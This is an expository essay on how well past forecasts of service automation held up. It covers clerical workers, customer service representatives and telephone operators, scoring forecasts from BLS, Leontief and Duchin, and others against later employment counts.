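# How accurate past forecasts of service automation have been

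## What was forecast, and how to tell whether it came true

Service automation is the use of machines for work that people do for customers and in offices, such as answering questions, taking orders, typing letters, keeping accounts and counting out cash. People have forecast its effect on jobs since the first commercial computers of the 1950s. Some expected whole occupations to vanish, while others expected them to keep growing. Many of the target dates have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with actual job counts and ask how accurate they were and how much their record should influence new forecasts.

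The forecasts repeatedly cover the same occupations: clerical workers (typists, secretaries, bookkeepers and data-entry staff), telephone operators, bank tellers, telemarketers and customer service representatives. Telephone operators connected calls and looked up numbers. Telemarketers call people to sell to them, while customer service representatives mostly deal with people who get in touch themselves, to query a bill or complain. Some of these occupations are still very large. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 table *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, nearly 1.9 million general secretaries and administrative assistants, and 339,200 tellers, but only 40,400 word processors and typists.

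The technology changed several times over the same period. Mainframe computers took over payrolls, billing and account records, and word processors later let a typist correct a page without retyping it. Cash machines paid out money without a teller. Telephone menus had callers press a number to choose a service, and speech recognition let them say what they wanted instead. Scripted chatbots matched typed questions to answers staff had written in advance. Language-model agents, the newest of these technologies, compose their own replies and can also take actions in a company's systems, such as issuing a refund.

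### Five kinds of claim

"Machines will take over customer service" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

A capability forecast is a claim about when a machine will be able to do a task or job. Testing the machine shows whether the forecast was right, regardless of whether anyone loses a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2018) made a claim about capability when it said that people still outperformed machines at customer service.

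An adoption forecast predicts how many organisations will use a technology, or what share of customer contacts it will handle. That share depends on what counts as "handled", since a chatbot may greet every customer but pass most of them to a person. The resolution rate, the share of requests that a machine settles without passing them on, is the stricter measure.

An at-risk estimate, or exposure estimate, identifies jobs that technology could in principle do, without predicting whether or when it will. An employer's plan is an organisation's announced intention to replace its own staff with machines, and can be checked against its later payroll. An employment projection is a forecast of how many people will hold a given job at a given date.

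In August 2026, BLS published AI exposure categories alongside employment projections, and customer service representatives appear in both. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that they are among 206 occupations in the highest of four exposure groups. BLS also projected that the occupation would shrink by 5.3 percent between 2025 and 2035. The two results are compatible. In the notes to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS warned that a category is not a forecast of employment, nor an estimate of how likely firms are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace.

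A hypothetical call centre shows how much the five kinds of forecast can differ. Its 100 agents each handle 10,000 contacts a year, a million in total. An engineer forecasts that within five years a machine will be able to settle 60 percent of those contacts. A consultant concludes that 60 jobs are at risk. The machine's vendor expects it to handle half of all contacts. The management announces that it will cut 40 jobs, and an economist projects a staff of 60 to 65 on that basis.

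Five years later, a trial shows that the engineer was right: the machine can settle 60 percent of the original mix of contacts. But the company has installed it in only part of the business, because the rest runs on an old billing system that the machine can't access. Contacts have also risen to 1.5 million, because the company has more customers and they get in touch more readily. The machine settles 300,000 of these contacts, which leaves 1.2 million for people. The remaining contacts are harder, so each agent handles 9,600 a year instead of 10,000, and the company needs 125 agents.

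The capability forecast was correct, but the employment projection was wrong about the direction of change, because employment rose. The vendor predicted that half of contacts would be automated, but only 20 percent were, and the management's plan failed. The consultant never said the jobs would disappear, so that forecast was neither right nor wrong. Offshoring can also make a wrong projection look right. If the company had then moved 65 of the 125 jobs to another country, only 60 would remain at home, and the economist's projection would appear correct even though automation had not reduced the total.

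### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly takes seven steps. Their order matters because most ways of cheating, or of fooling oneself, involve seeing the outcome too soon.

1. Find the original wording. Forecasts change in the retelling, and usually get bolder. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computerisation, and their headline figure was 47 percent of US jobs. Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, described this as a "forecast of a 47-percent decline" in jobs over 20 years, whereas Frey and Osborne themselves insisted, in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, that it "wasn't even a prediction". A scorer who works from the retelling may mark down a forecast that its supposed makers disown.

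2. Fix the quantity, the place and the date. "Customer service jobs" might mean one official US occupation, with under 2 percent of all jobs. It might also mean every occupation that calls for customer service skills, and BLS put those at about a quarter of all employment in 2016. The date needs as much care as the quantity. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) makes the point that the error in a prediction for one end year may reflect events peculiar to that year, above all if it falls in a recession. BLS projected in one edition of its careers guide, under *Customer Service Representatives*, that the occupation would grow by 15 percent from 2010 to 2020. The end year then turned out to be the first of the COVID-19 pandemic, and BLS chose not to evaluate that set of projections at all.

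3. Choose the outcome series before looking at the answer. BLS counts customer service representatives in two ways. One count comes from a survey of employers; the other belongs to the projections programme, which adds the self-employed and some smaller groups. The Daily Herald, a newspaper, reported from the employer survey that the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. That implies that roughly 2.6 million remained, some 80,000 fewer than the 2025 figure in the projections table. The table's projected loss for the whole decade to 2035 is only 141,800, so a scorer who picks the series afterwards has plenty of room to flatter or sink a forecast. The survey is also slow to register change. Each estimate pools six rounds of data from three years, as the Job Center of Wisconsin explained in *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program Estimates*, so a sudden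 fall would show up late and flattened.

4. Check whether the job's definition changed. US occupation codes come from the Standard Occupational Classification, which the government revised in 2010 and again in 2018. The White House budget office, OMB (2009), said that it would consider further revisions every ten years after that, so almost any ten-year projection will straddle one.

5. Compare the forecast with a naive one. In BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, a naive model is any that is simple to estimate and needs no sophisticated system. The version for occupations assumes that each keeps its present share of all jobs. If tellers hold 0.3 percent of jobs at the start, the rule gives them 0.3 percent at the end. A forecaster who cannot beat that has gained nothing by studying the occupation. (BLS did beat it for 475 of 820 detailed occupations in its latest *Occupational Projections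 Evaluation*, for 2014–24.)

6. Record direction, size and timing separately. A forecast can pass on one and fail badly on another, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" hides which.

7. Mark as unscorable whatever nobody can test. A claim with no date belongs here, and so does a claim about a quantity that no one measured. It should count neither as a hit nor as a miss.

The fourth step causes the most trouble in practice. The official 2018 definition of customer service representatives, which World Of Taxonomy reproduces, covers people who give basic or scripted information in answer to routine enquiries. It excludes those whose main duties are sales, installation, repair or technical support. If a company gave its routine questions to a chatbot and retrained its agents to diagnose faults, they would no longer be counted as customer service representatives, though they would all still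 have jobs talking to customers. The occupation also includes staff at insurers, banks and shops, so it only approximates "call-centre workers", and a forecast about call centres needs a different count if one exists.

Evaluators have handled changed occupation codes in several ways, each with drawbacks. BLS dropped its 1982–95 projections from evaluation because the old classification differed too much from the one in use by 1995. For 2012–22 it kept only occupations whose codes matched one to one. This excluded jobs that had changed enough to need a new code, which may well be the ones that technology had altered most. For 2014–24 BLS instead mapped old codes to new ones, adding occupations together or splitting them by their past proportions. This keeps every occupation in the comparison, but some of the "actual" numbers are then estimates.

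The sixth step needs a standard for what counts as a good result, and there is no official one. In his introduction to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri's *Evaluating the 1995 BLS Projections* (1997), Neal Rosenthal, then in charge of the projections office, acknowledged that if an occupation grew by 20 percent and BLS had projected 10 or 30, he could not say whether the projection was good or bad. The suggested test was whether a user would have made the same decision with a perfect projection. If so, the error does not matter to that user. This rule is sensible, but it means that the same forecast can be good enough for a school-leaver and useless to a company signing a ten-year lease on a call centre.

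Forecasting only the direction of change is easy in a growing economy. Of the 348 occupations in that 1997 evaluation, 231 grew between 1984 and 1995, so guessing "up" every time would have scored 66 percent. Forecasting declines takes more skill, and declines are also the cases that matter for automation. In 1984, for example, BLS analysts correctly judged that word-processing equipment would reduce the need for typists, but they underestimated by how much.

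### A worked example: customer service representatives, 2008 to 2018

In *Occupational employment projections to 2018*, Lacey and Wright (2009) projected about 399,500 more customer service representatives over the decade and attributed the growth to businesses' "growing emphasis on relationships with customers". The accompanying BLS news release, *Employment Projections* (2009), listed this as the third-largest gain of any occupation, behind registered nurses and home health aides.

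BLS forecast how many jobs the United States would have in one occupation, code 43-4051, in 2018, starting from the 2008 figure. It assumed full employment in 2018. The natural source for checking the forecast is BLS's own projections database, because the 2008 figure came from there. Handel's article gives the 2018 result from that database.

| | 2008 | 2018, BLS projection | 2018, naive forecast | 2018, actual |
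|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives (thousands) | 2,252.4 | 2,651.9 | 2,480.3 | 2,972.6 |
| All jobs (thousands) | 150,930 | 166,204 | 166,204 | 160,959 |
| Share of all jobs | 1.49% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 1.85% |
| Growth in the occupation since 2008 | – | +17.7% | +10.1% | +32.0% |

The naive column shows the 2008 share, 1.49 percent, multiplied by the total number of jobs that BLS projected for 2018. Using the projected total keeps the comparison fair, because nobody in 2009 knew the actual total.

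BLS evaluators divide the error by the actual figure. For the level of employment that gives

(2,651.9 − 2,972.6) ÷ 2,972.6 = −10.8 percent.

The BLS projection was about 11 percent too low, or 320,700 jobs, and the naive forecast was 16.6 percent too low. Measured by shares, BLS was too low by 0.25 percentage points and the naive forecast by 0.35, so BLS's work on the occupation removed a little under a third of the naive forecast's error.

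Measuring the error as a percentage of customer service representative jobs in 2018 understates it, because most of those jobs already existed in 2008. BLS projected 399,500 additional jobs, but the actual increase was 720,200, so the projected growth was only 55 percent of the actual growth. BLS also expected 166.2 million jobs of all kinds in 2018, but there were 161.0 million, a shortfall it attributed to the unusually long recovery from the 2007–09 recession. That overestimate raised its projection for customer service representatives, bringing it closer to the actual number. Applying the occupation's projected share of all jobs to the actual total gives about 2,568,000, nearly 14 percent too low, so it is useful to score the share as well as the level.

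Two changes in definition could have contributed to the gap. First, the projection used the 2000 occupational classification, while the 2018 count used the 2010 version. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found that 81 of 840 occupations could not be compared across the two versions, and said the new definitions might have had some limited effect even on the others. Handel compares customer service representatives directly, under the same code. Second, BLS later stopped counting second jobs and unpaid family workers in total employment. Its 2008 total included about 1.7 million second jobs, but removing them raises the naive share only from 1.49 to 1.51 percent, which is too small a change to explain an actual share of 1.85 percent.

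BLS correctly forecast that the occupation would grow, and that it would grow faster than employment as a whole. It badly underestimated the size of the growth, forecasting 18 percent against an actual 32 percent, but still did better than the naive forecast. By Rosenthal's test, the error did not matter to a careers adviser in 2009, since either figure meant that there would be work. Someone planning recruitment or training for the whole industry, however, would have prepared for little more than half of the new posts.

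Whether a projection beats a naive forecast can depend on which naive rule is used, so the rule should always be stated. In the employer survey, the occupation grew by 22.7 percent between 1999 and 2009. Repeating that growth from the 2008 base gives about 2,764,000 jobs in 2018, which is only 7 percent too low and closer than the BLS projection. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the survey covers fewer kinds of worker and its 2009 figure was not available when BLS made the projection. BLS applies the constant-share rule to all its occupations. The scorer should choose a rule before seeing the results, for the same reason as with the outcome series.

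Timing is harder to score, because BLS named only an end year and said nothing about the path to it. In 2009, BLS projected 2,651,900 customer service representatives for 2018. The occupation climbed to about three million by 2019 and then fell back, and Lacey and Wright had foreseen neither movement. Because the projections table for 2025 has 2,666,000, within 1 percent of the 2018 projection, a scorer who was loose about dates could wrongly call the projection almost perfect but seven years late.

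It is also impossible to tell from the 2018 figure what effect automation had. Telephone menus, company websites and the first chatbots were all in use during a decade in which the occupation grew nearly five times as fast as total employment. They plainly did not stop it growing, but it might have grown even faster without them. Handel points out that the effects of self-service, offshoring and older office software began long before modern AI and may still be continuing, which makes it difficult to attribute any change in the number of jobs to one technology.

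Employment of telemarketers, the other large telephone occupation in the 2009 projections, fell instead of rising. BLS expected it to fall by 11.1 percent, from 341,600 to 303,800, but by 2018 it had fallen by 50.9 percent, to 167,700. BLS got the direction right for both occupations but projected much too little change. If the two errors are added with their signs, 320,700 too few and 136,100 too many, the smaller cancels over two-fifths of the larger. BLS avoids this in its own evaluations by ignoring the signs when it sums the errors.

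## Forecasts of office automation in the 1970s and 1980s

When computers first took over office records in the United States, forecasters often predicted that they would displace large numbers of clerks, but clerical employment grew for the next twenty years. In *Impact of new electronic technology* (1982), Riche, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the number of clerical workers at about 10 million in 1960 and more than 18 million in 1980. Riche explained that the volume of office work had grown faster than computers could take it over, and that computers had made new work affordable, such as management reports that would have cost too much to compile by hand.

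The rise is even more striking over a longer period. Hunt and Hunt, two economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, found in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986) that clerks made up just under a tenth of American workers in 1940, 12 percent in 1950 and 19.6 percent in 1980. The level depends heavily on who counts as a clerk. Hunt and Hunt used the 1970 census definitions, which included cashiers, mail carriers and teachers' aides. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for the US Congress, left out cashiers and arrived at 16.9 percent for 1980. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in the economist David Deming's newsletter *Forked Lightning*, covers only office and administrative support jobs and gives 12.7 percent. Each series is good for following a trend, but switching from one to another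 could produce an apparent fall of seven points within a single year.

By the early 1980s, people again feared that machines would displace workers. Microprocessors, which put a computer's central circuits on one small chip, had made it cheap to give each clerk a machine. Offices also seemed likely to attract investment, because employers had spent less than $2,000 on equipment per office worker, compared with about $25,000 per factory worker. Between 1981 and 1982 the number of clerical jobs fell, which, as Hunt and Hunt pointed out, had not happened in the previous quarter of a century.

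### Projecting the trend: BLS and Drennan

BLS projected that clerical jobs would grow 26.5 percent, from 18.7 million in 1982 to 23.7 million in 1995, slightly less than the 28.1 percent it projected for all jobs. Hunt and Hunt split the projected clerical growth into three parts: a gain of 28.1 points from growth in total employment, a gain of 1.6 points from the concentration of clerks in faster-growing industries, and a loss of 3.1 points from falling staffing ratios.

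BLS allowed for a loss of only 588,000 jobs from office technology and everything else that might change how industries staffed their offices. It projected that clerks' share of all jobs would slip from 20.4 to 20.1 percent, which hardly differed from the naive forecast that the share would stay the same. Even this small loss was a change from the past, because clerical staffing ratios had been rising. Clerical workers were the only major occupational group for which BLS expected the trend to reverse.

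The projections for individual occupations varied much more. BLS expected data-entry jobs to fall by 10.7 percent and stenographer jobs by 7.8 percent. It expected typist jobs to grow by 15.8 percent, secretary jobs by 30 percent and computer operator jobs by 76 percent. BLS assumed that employers would need fewer typists per hundred staff, which alone would have removed 12.5 percent of the 1982 typist jobs, but it expected general growth to more than make up for the loss. It also expected jobs for customer service representatives, then a narrow category of about 89,000 people, to grow by 39 percent.

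Matthew Drennan of Columbia University made a simpler projection in 1983 for six industries that did a lot of office work, including banking, insurance and business services. Drennan assumed that from 1983 each industry would grow as it had in 1969–79, and that its mix of occupations would keep shifting as it had in 1970–78. Under these assumptions, clerical jobs in the six industries would rise from 3.1 million in 1978 to 4.2 million in 1990, while their share of the industries' workers would fall from 40 to 37 percent. Adding half a percentage point to annual productivity growth lowered the projection for 1990 to 3.9 million clerical jobs.

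### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for developing input-output analysis, and in 1984 he and Faye Duchin, both of New York University, used it to study automation up to 2000. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. An insurer buys paper, the paper mill buys electricity, and so on back along the chain. Let *A* stand for that table, *y* for what final customers want, and *x* for the total output of each industry. In the simplest version of the method,

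*x* = *Ax* + *y*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*,

where *I* is the matrix equivalent of the number one. A further table, *L*, gives the number of workers in each occupation per unit of output, so the jobs in each occupation are *Lx*. Leontief and Duchin's full model also tracked the investment that growing industries need. They represented automation by changing the coefficients: an automated office would need more computers and fewer typists for each unit of output. For the growth in final demand they relied mainly on the BLS forecast.

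Leontief and Duchin ran four scenarios. One froze technology at its 1980 level, and two let computers spread at different speeds. All three required more workers than the country was likely to have, because they allowed for productivity growth only from computers. For the fourth scenario, Leontief and Duchin therefore reduced demand until jobs matched the expected labour force. In that scenario, which Hunt and Hunt examined, clerical jobs fall from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, while total employment grows by 34 percent. The number of secretaries falls by 7.2 percent and the number of office-machine operators by 72.4 percent.

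The restriction on productivity produced odd results elsewhere. Computers do little for farm workers, so the model projected that farm employment would grow by nearly 46 percent after decades of decline. Hunt and Hunt argued that this implausible result made the model a poor guide for policy, since it compared automation with a world that could never exist. The last scenario also cannot show whether automation causes mass unemployment, because it assumed full employment.

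In their 1986 book, Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. Leontief had been gloomier in two earlier articles. In 1982 he wrote in *Scientific American* that "Computers are now taking on the jobs of white-collar workers", and in 1983 he compared displaced workers to horses after the arrival of the tractor. The economist Timothy Taylor revisited both articles in 2016 on his blog, Conversable Economist, and noted that US unemployment had fallen to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods since they appeared. He thought Leontief's worry about unequal incomes had held up much better.

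### The fivefold typist

The model's results for secretaries and typists depended on Leontief and Duchin's assumption that a word processor would save 80 percent of the labour of typing. A typist could then do five times as much work in the same time. Hunt and Hunt called this a 500 percent gain in productivity, though strictly it is a gain of 400 percent.

Leontief and Duchin took the figure from a two-page unsigned article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management* in 1978, which put the increase in output at between 500 and 1,000 percent. The other evidence they cited showed far smaller gains. Two studies, one of a Wall Street law firm, supported savings of up to 50 percent, and a research organisation had reduced its labour needs by 20 percent.

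How much did the choice matter? Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70 percent of typists would have word processors by 1990, and that the machines would affect all of their work. They applied the same rates to secretaries, but assumed that only 24 percent of secretaries typed full-time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. On average, then, typing took up about 39 percent of a secretary's time. Multiplying these figures together gives the direct effect on the labour needed for a fixed amount of work in 1990:

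| Labour saved by a word processor | Fewer typists needed | Fewer secretaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Leontief and Duchin's assumption) | 56% | 22% |
| 50% (upper figure in two other studies) | 35% | 14% |
| 20% (one research organisation) | 14% | 5% |

The table leaves out the networked office systems that Leontief and Duchin modelled separately. Even so, replacing one magazine article with another source could cut the direct effect by three-quarters, and more careful work on the input-output tables would not have corrected for that. Hunt and Hunt praised Leontief and Duchin for stating their assumptions openly, unlike BLS, which did not explain why it had changed its staffing ratios. But they warned that the model's elegance could mislead readers into thinking that the forecast came from the model rather than from the assumptions.

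### Roessner on banks and insurers

David Roessner led a ten-person team at Georgia Tech that forecast how automation would affect clerical work in banking and insurance up to 2000. The team listed the technologies it expected and when they would arrive, then had eight experts from each industry revise the list over two rounds. It broke each clerical job into six functions, such as input, processing and communication, and estimated how much time technology would save on each. It then applied those savings to a workload that it assumed would grow linearly.

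In banking, for example, the workload projected for 2000 would have needed just over 2 million clerks at 1980 productivity. Technology was expected to save 58.8 percent of their time, reducing the number needed to 824,000, compared with 1.1 million in 1980. For the two industries together, the number of clerks rises from 2.02 million in 1980 to a projected 2.18 million in 1990, then falls to 1.90 million in 1995 and 1.39 million in 2000. The number falls steeply at the end because the projected savings accelerate and the workload doesn't. The fall also depends on the team's expectation that optical scanning and voice recognition would be in widespread use by 1992, and that artificial intelligence would provide "self-generating" software by 1998.

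The team should have worried more that its projected savings were nearly the same for every kind of clerk. It projected that in 2000 each of the twelve groups in banking would need between 39 and 47 percent of the time it had needed in 1980. Roessner suggested that market forces might even out the gains, but between 1970 and 1978 telephone operators' share of bank staff had fallen by 60 percent, while computer operators' share had more than doubled. Hunt and Hunt suspected that the six functions were too general to show real differences between jobs.

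The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in December 1985 but did not quantify it. It thought office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and eventually perhaps decline in absolute terms, and it judged an absolute reduction in clerical jobs "highly likely". The agency drew on a paper it had commissioned from Roessner, so its view was not fully independent. It also had some evidence of its own from insurance. Between 1970 and 1978, insurers cut typists by 12 percent, file clerks by 20 percent and key operators by 22 percent, but their total clerical staff still rose by 8 percent because the market was growing.

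The projections with numbers compare as follows:

| Forecaster | Coverage | Period | Clerical jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Whole economy | 1982–95 | +26.5% | +28.1% |
| Drennan | Six industries | 1978–90 | +34% | +45% |
| Leontief and Duchin | Whole economy | 1982–95 | −1.4% | +34.0% |
| Roessner | Banking and insurance | 1980–2000 | −31% | – |

### Hunt and Hunt's reply

Hunt and Hunt agreed with everyone they reviewed that clerical employment growth was slowing, but they disputed the size and speed of the effects predicted by Leontief and Duchin and by Roessner.

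Their main objection was that both studies had assumed automation would revolutionize office work without changing what customers bought. If automation made insurance and banking much cheaper to provide, prices should fall and people should buy more. Firms might also invent services that had not been practical before. Roessner's straight-line workload projection did not allow for these effects, and neither did Drennan's alternative projection, which raised productivity without raising sales.

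They also argued that each unit of output needed more and more information. Of the roughly 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982, they attributed about 3 million to economic growth, 600,000 to the growth of industries that employed many clerks, and up to 450,000 to rising staffing ratios, which automation should have lowered. Word processors might even add to the work, because managers ask for more drafts once a page is easy to change. Leontief and Duchin had dismissed this as a temporary effect that good management could eliminate.

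The "paperless office" was the idea that electronic documents would replace paper. In 1982 Riche expected images on a screen to increasingly replace paper, but gave no date or quantity, so the forecast can't be scored. A narrower forecast had failed by 1986. According to Hunt and Hunt, many experts had thought that electronic transfers would replace paper transactions in finance by the early 1980s.

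Hunt and Hunt's remaining objections were practical. Equipment cost money to buy, install and maintain, staff needed training, and systems broke down. An office with one secretary would not dismiss her because she typed faster. Yet Leontief and Duchin had assumed that word processors would spread at the same rate in firms of every size and industry. Hunt and Hunt also asked whether anyone would base policy on Roessner's breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s".

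Hunt and Hunt relied on staffing ratios from 1972–82, when the personal computer had barely reached the office, to judge a forecast about its later effects, which weakened their case. Clerical staffing ratios had already begun to fall in finance, the heaviest user of office technology, though the industry's growth outweighed the effect by more than six to one. The clerical share of all jobs had also stopped rising after 1980. Hunt and Hunt noticed this, but the recession of 1980–82 could also explain it, and the number of secretaries had started growing again in 1983.

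Their own forecast was that clerical jobs would grow at an average or slightly below-average rate, and that an absolute decline in the foreseeable future was "extremely unlikely". They expected routine back-office jobs to grow much more slowly than average, and jobs dealing with customers to grow at least as fast as average. They wrote of secretarial jobs that "the absolute number of these jobs will definitely increase".

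### What happened to clerical jobs

According to Deming's Forked Lightning, the share of American workers in office and administrative support peaked at 12.7 percent in 1980 and had fallen to 6.8 percent by 2022. The forecasters were therefore writing just after the long rise had ended, though none of them could have been sure of it.

Scoring the forecasts at their own target dates is harder, since BLS never evaluated its 1982–95 projections, but a rough test is possible. Suppose that the share fell by the same amount every year between 1980 and 2022, and multiply it by total employment in the government's household survey:

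| | 1980 | 1995 | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment (millions) | 99.3 | 124.9 | 136.9 | 158.3 |
| Office support share | 12.7% | 10.6% (interpolated) | 9.9% (interpolated) | 6.8% |
| Office support workers (millions) | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 10.8 |

On these assumptions, there were still slightly more office support workers in 1995 and 2000 than in 1980, and the fall in absolute numbers came later. The result for 2000 is fairly robust, because the number would have dropped below its 1980 level by then only if about three-fifths of the 42-year decline in share had happened in the first 20 years. The result for 1995 is less certain, because a somewhat faster early decline in share would reverse it.

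BLS's figure for 1995 was too high. BLS projected that clerical jobs would grow almost as fast as all jobs, but the office share of jobs fell throughout the period. Leontief and Duchin probably erred in the other direction. They projected that the clerical share would drop by about a quarter between 1982 and 1995, but at a steady rate of decline the actual share would not have fallen that far until the early 2000s. BLS came closer if the share had fallen by less than about 1.3 percentage points by 1995; otherwise Leontief and Duchin did. Comparing the forecasts with Deming's series can't settle which was closer, because both forecasts also included cashiers and the series doesn't.

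Hunt and Hunt were probably right that the number of clerical jobs would not fall over the following decade. They were wrong that growth would stay close to average, and by 2022 the number of clerical jobs had fallen, which they had thought very unlikely.

Typists are the clearest case. BLS counted 974,900 of them in 1982 and projected about 1.13 million for 1995. In 2025 it counted 40,400 word processors and typists, 96 percent fewer than in 1982, and changes of definition can't explain a drop that large. Leontief and Duchin were right about the direction, although they relied on an unreliable magazine article. Deming attributes the decline of office work to the personal computer, which made documents easy to alter, copy and search, so firms needed fewer people to transcribe and file them.

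Secretaries are harder to count. For the early 1980s, BLS counted 2.3 million, Hunt and Hunt's census series just over 4 million, and Leontief and Duchin nearly 5 million. None of these is comparable with the BLS figure of nearly 1.9 million for 2025, which leaves out legal, medical and executive secretaries. But Deming finds that secretaries, administrative assistants and typists together make up no larger a share of all jobs now than in 1920, when the share was below the 3 percent it reached in 1950. That implies fewer than 4.75 million of them in 2022, compared with about 5 million secretaries and typists in Hunt and Hunt's census figures for 1980. Hunt and Hunt's "definitely" therefore looks wrong in the long run, even though total employment grew by nearly 60 percent in the meantime.

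The forecasters were more accurate about how secretaries' work would change. They expected secretaries to need a wider variety of skills, and the Cleveland Fed's *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025) reports that the share of New York's administrative assistants with a four-year degree rose from 9.5 percent in 1980 to 31.5 percent in 2015. Degrees became more common everywhere, but the increase outside metropolitan areas was about half as large. The forecasters also expected customer-facing clerical jobs to persist, which fits the later growth in the number of customer service representatives.

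In their Cleveland Fed paper, Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro also provide evidence that the speed of office automation depends on cost. Between 1980 and 2015 the clerical share of employment, which they define to include sales jobs, fell by 6.5 percentage points in the most expensive third of US cities and by 2.3 points in the cheapest third. Their explanation is that software costs about the same everywhere, while a clerk has to earn enough to live nearby, so an employer in New York saves more by automating than one in Billings, Montana. This supports Hunt and Hunt's complaint about uniform rates of adoption. It also suggests that technology was reducing clerical work, as the pessimists had predicted.

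Roessner's job numbers are hard to check because changes in classification make it difficult to count clerks in banking and insurance consistently. His technology dates are easier to judge. Software that could write working programs from ordinary instructions came into general use only in the 2020s, about 25 years later than he expected. Hunt and Hunt had argued that even ten-year projections of occupations were at the limit of forecasters' abilities, and that beyond ten years it was too easy to imagine a technology without the costs, faults and reluctant customers that would slow it down.

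## Forecasts for telephone operators and bank tellers

The clerical totals of the 1980s covered dozens of jobs and many kinds of machine. Telephone operators and bank tellers are easier to follow because people expected a specific machine to take over each job: the automatic exchange, and later speech recognition, for operators, and the cash machine for tellers. BLS nevertheless projected in 1983 that both occupations would grow until 1995. Both are now much smaller, but they shrank at different times.

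### Automatic exchanges

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by hand at a switchboard. According to a history from the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, operators completed several hundred calls an hour at busy times. If nobody answered, an operator might try to find the person around town. With automatic switching, callers made the connection themselves by turning a dial that controlled equipment at the exchange.

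Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between operators and nearly every other part of the business, which meant that AT&T could not replace the switchboard without changing much else.

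By 1920 AT&T employed roughly 1 percent of the US workforce, and telephone operation was the largest source of work for white, American-born women under 20, according to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. AT&T automated over half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Because cities changed over at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare young women's work in cities with and without automated exchanges.

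Research on telephone operators found that automation eliminated most of their jobs but did not reduce employment among the young women who came of age afterwards, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to make up for the loss. Women who were already operators, however, were more likely ten years later to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Forecasters would therefore have been right to predict hardship for existing operators but wrong to predict mass unemployment among young women.

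Nationally, the number of operators kept rising long after automation began because telephone use was growing quickly. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, from an online encyclopedia of engineering history, puts AT&T's peak at over 350,000 in the late 1940s. Gizmodo, a technology site, gives a similar peak and says the number had dropped below 250,000 by 1960. Unions accused AT&T of causing mass technological unemployment. The company replied that it had mostly not replaced operators who left or retired.

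### The 1983 projection for operators

*Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) gives BLS's forecast for three kinds of telephone operator. Switchboard operators answered calls for organisations such as hotels and hospitals. Central-office operators helped telephone companies' customers place calls, and directory-assistance operators looked up numbers.

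| Thousands of jobs | 1982 | 1995, BLS projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard operators | 172 | 213 | +24% |
| Central-office operators | 109 | 87 | −20% |
| Directory-assistance operators | 38 | 43 | +15% |
| All telephone operators | 318 | 343 | +8% |

BLS expected technology to greatly reduce the need for central-office operators. Hunt and Hunt calculated that falling staffing ratios alone would have eliminated 55.6 percent of 1982 operator jobs, the largest such drop for any clerical occupation, but BLS expected economic growth to replace most of them. Leontief and Duchin, who were pessimistic about secretaries, projected almost no change in the number of telephone operators, from 355,000 in 1982 to 356,000 in 1995.

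The Communications Workers of America, the operators' main union, reported in *National Operator Conference Takes on Challenges of Change* that the number of union telephone operators fell 60 percent, from 110,000 before the 1984 break-up of AT&T's Bell System to 43,755 in December 1994. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected a drop of only 12 percent for central-office and directory-assistance operators together, from 147,000 to 130,000.

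Some of the work went to non-union companies, which the union's figures leave out. Those companies would have needed about 86,000 operators to bring the total up to BLS's 130,000, but they could have had at most about 37,000 in 1982. Operator jobs at telephone companies therefore almost certainly disappeared faster than BLS forecast.

BLS's projection for all operators was probably also too high. If non-union companies had kept their 37,000 operators, switchboard jobs would have had to grow by about 90,000 for BLS to be right, more than twice the growth it projected. Total operator employment may still have fallen very little by 1995, before the large drop in switchboard jobs, in which case Leontief and Duchin's forecast was close.

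### AT&T's speech-recognition plan

In March 1992 AT&T announced that a computer would take over many of the calls its operators still handled. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992) reported that the company would replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators by December 1994. AT&T had 18,000 operators at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*. Because this employer's plan included a number and a date, we can check how accurate it was.

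The system handled calls that needed special billing, such as collect calls, which the person receiving the call pays for. The caller dialled 0 and the number, then said what type of call it was. The computer recorded the caller's name, rang the other person, played the recording and asked whether they would accept the charge. Callers who said "operator" were connected to a human operator.

Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, described the technology from inside AT&T. The computer had to recognise only five spoken choices: four types of call and the word "operator". In early trials, about a fifth of callers' replies also contained background noise or extra words, which caused errors in the recognisers of the time. AT&T's engineers solved this in 1990 with a recogniser that could pick a key word out of a sentence. In later field trials, the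 system automated about 95 percent of the calls that were candidates for automation.

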